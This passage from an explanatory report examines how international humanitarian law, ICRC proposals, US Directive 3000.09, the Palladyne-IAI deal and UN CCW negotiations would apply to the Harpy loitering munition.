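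Some radars serve both civil and military users. The American ARSR-4, for example, supplies data to both the Federal Aviation Administration and the Air Force. In wartime, an enemy radar like this can become a military objective through its use, but the attacker must still show that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The attacker must also weigh the civilian harm, which many lawyers take to include foreseeable indirect harm, such as a collision between airliners that controllers can no longer see. The legality of an attack could therefore depend on whether the airspace is already closed to airliners.

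A dual-use radar's signal does not reveal its legal status, because the radar may send the same pulses before and after it begins feeding an air-defence network. Large air-traffic radars usually stand at fixed sites, so planners who want to attack a particular dual-use radar often know where it is. They can assess the harm at that one site and use a weapon that flies to coordinates. Adding the radar's type to an emitter library would instead expose every radar of that type in the area to attack, including those with no military use. This is a practical concern with the Harpy NG, whose seeker reportedly covers the frequencies of long-range air-traffic radars.

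### The Red Cross position

In 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC published a report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which proposed combining three kinds of control. The first limits how forces use the weapon, including its target types, area and operating time. The second controls the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians away. The third keeps people supervising the weapon and able to intervene. The limits on a Harpy are mainly of the first kind.

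In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It proposed regulating the rest through a combination of limits. The first ban would not cover a Harpy, because it is aimed at equipment, even though its warhead can kill a radar crew. It is less clear whether the second ban would cover one, because a Harpy's users know the type of target but not which radar it will hit.

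The proposed limit on target types is the easiest for a Harpy to meet. The ICRC suggests restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A Harpy whose library held only missile radars would meet this limit, but one whose library included a dual-use radar would not, because such a radar becomes a military objective only through its use.

The ICRC would also limit duration, area and scale so that a person could make a judgement about a specific attack. It does not specify how many hours or square kilometres. Scale matters because a full battery of 54 Harpys, each searching a separate box of 400 square kilometres, would cover 21,600 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Slovenia. It is difficult to see how one commander could judge the risk to civilians across all of it.

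Two other limits proposed by the ICRC are harder for the standard Harpy to meet. The ICRC suggests using such weapons only where civilians are absent, which might mean open sea, empty desert or an evacuated front line. It also calls for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, which requires a working data link. The ICRC proposes these limits in combination, so it is unclear whether a very small area could make up for the lack of a link.

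Two academics, Bode and Watts, argue for similar rules in a post on the ICRC's blog that gives their own views. They object that the precise target of a loitering munition is unclear both at launch and in flight. They want a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons operating without human control and regulate the others. Their concern applies more clearly to the Harpy than to a weapon whose operator approves each target.

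### US Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed published national policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, that an operator has selected.

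The US directive expressly excludes a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, from the term "specific target group". An operator who programs a Harpy to attack one model of radar has chosen a type of target, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the directive, however narrow its emitter library.

The clause on time and area requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023) notes that the original 2012 directive contained only the time limit and that the new one added geography. The revision also replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he considers a softer requirement.

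The directive sets no maximum area or search time. A commander can order a nine-hour search of an entire province and still comply, as long as the weapon stays in the province and stops after nine hours. The clause therefore requires the weapon to obey its limits, but whether those limits are acceptable depends on the law of war. The directive has no equivalent limit on target types. Instead, before development, senior officials must verify that the weapon's targeting logic and planned use account for risks to objects that are not targets.

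The directive also does not set an error rate. It lists jamming, decoys and coding errors among the causes of failure, and requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Officials would have to decide whether a false-match probability of 1 per cent is acceptable.

The directive also does not require a person to approve each target. Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote it, explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" can come from a commander who authorises the use of force and an operator who launches the weapon. His example is a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. By that reasoning, authorising a Harpy at launch could satisfy the policy. However, the missile's flight would be short, so its commander would have to anticipate far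 less than a commander launching a Harpy.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive's waivers and called for transparent reviews and a binding treaty. It also noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency. Horowitz thinks any good weapon should be able to meet the requirements. For the Harpy, the value of the requirements depends mostly on what evidence the reviewers demand.

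### The plan to make Harpys in the United States

In June 2026 the American company Palladyne AI agreed with IAI to make and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US military. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop*, Palladyne will adapt the weapons to American requirements and make components in the United States, while IAI supplies engineering support and key subsystems. Neither company has announced a Pentagon order for Harpys under the agreement.

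Under the directive, a Harpy would need approval from senior officials before it could enter American service, because it fits none of the exemptions. These mainly cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and non-lethal weapons used against equipment. Marketing a weapon or experimenting with a prototype does not trigger the directive's special reviews.

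| Weapon | Likely status under the directive | Special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous, because the crew selects only a type of radar | Yes |
| Harop, with an operator selecting every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Mini Harpy with its "fully autonomous" option | Has both modes | Yes |
| Mini Harpy without that option | Semi-autonomous if an operator selects every target | No |

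The Mini Harpy could therefore avoid the senior review if Palladyne removed its autonomous mode. A promise from users to leave the mode switched off would be weaker grounds for exemption, because the exemption applies only to weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use.

Under the directive, a weapon that the department both develops and fields needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before fielding. IAI has already developed the Harpy, so the Pentagon might argue that buying it requires only the second review. But Palladyne's changes could count as formal development if they were extensive enough.

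The choice matters because, of the two reviews, only the first lists specific checks on time, area and risks to non-targets. If the Pentagon skipped it, senior officials would not have to verify those points separately, though the general clause on time and area would still apply through testing.

Reviewers who took the general clause seriously would want a Harpy to pass the kind of exclusion-zone test that the Air Force gave the HARM, preferably after hours without satellite navigation. They could also require it to stop attacking once its possible position error exceeded a safety margin. At the drift rate used earlier, the error would exceed a 4-kilometre margin after a little over two hours. The directive's call for testing against "adaptive adversaries" would justify adding decoys and radars that switch off to the test.

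Changes to the emitter library after approval could require another senior review. A new version of an approved weapon needs one if its intended targets differ substantially from those already approved. Adding one more missile radar would probably not meet that condition, but adding a class of dual-use radars might.

Ordinary weapons reviews would also apply to these munitions. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes a joint safety review for munitions that any US service might use in joint operations, and a separate legal review. These reviews could catch an unsafe fuze or an unlawful design, but they would not necessarily measure a false-match rate.

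Little is known about how the senior review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the department about the reviews and got little information. The public might never see a Harpy's test results, even if it passed.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Palladyne's chief executive is promoting the Israeli weapons partly on how quickly the company could deliver them, so a request for a waiver is plausible in a crisis. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which AGORA records as law, concerns notification of such waivers. This could at least alert Congress if the Pentagon waived the review.

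A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would be harder for the Harpy to satisfy. It would require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exclusions for urgent defensive systems and waivers for commanders. A standard Harpy with no link to an operator could not give anyone that time. The Mini Harpy's operator could have about 30 seconds in the earlier example, but the proposed five-second minimum would leave very little time to recognise a hospital in a camera image.

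### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The policy may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The January 2023 wording still appears to be the latest public version.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but it does not order the Pentagon to remove the time and area clause. The rewrite could therefore loosen the rules or tighten them. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the Defense Secretary about loosening them in a letter that credited the existing procedures with keeping weapons "geographically delimited in use" and allowing for termination. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*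 (2026) also quotes his warning that adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents with hastily fielded weapons. For example, an adversary could place a decoy radar beside a village to draw a Harpy strike there.

A small change to the Pentagon's definitions could matter as much as a change to the safeguards. If a model of radar counted as a "specific target group", the Harpy could be reclassified as semi-autonomous and no longer need the senior review, without any change to the weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

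Congress was also considering its own rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would make some of the directive's testing procedures law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved the rules, which is only one step towards enactment. Incident reports would be especially useful for the Harpy because no armed force now publishes its mistakes with such weapons.

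### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members work by consensus. The 18 December 2025 version of their expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A Harpy appears to fit this description. The group's agreement on this wording is provisional until it agrees on everything.

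The same limits have featured in the group's work for years. Its 2023 report listed limits on target types and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation as ways to comply with the law. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group's 2026 sessions were to build on its earlier recommendations. If the final rules keep these limits in general terms, a Harpy could meet them with almost no changes.

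| Limit | What the Harpy has | What a stricter rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | An emitter library | No entries for dual-use radars, and a maximum false-match rate |
| Duration | Limited fuel and possibly a programmed cut-off | A fixed cut-off tied to the age of the last survey |
| Area | Preset waypoints | A check of the radar's position before the dive |
| Scale | Up to 54 weapons in a battery | A limit on how many weapons one decision can release |

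The stricter versions would require governments to agree on numbers or tests, which the ICRC position and the US directive both avoid. More general wording has also been disputed. Reaching Critical Will reports that early in 2026 some participants complained that the draft left out previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A reliability requirement could help with the Harpy if it obliged states to measure false matches before using the weapon.

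According to WILPF, support for negotiating on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 states to over 70 at the March session. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 66 members of the convention among the supporting states. In a joint paper to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025), supporters had already called the draft a sufficient basis for the group's work. But under consensus rules, a large majority cannot outvote the rest.

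The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva that month to start developing international rules. The United States and Russia, among others, oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough.

Several Harpy owners have been cautious too. In 2023, India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained. China has supported a ban in principle, but its 2022 paper to the expert group defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A Harpy does not learn in flight, so China's Harpys would fall outside that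 definition.
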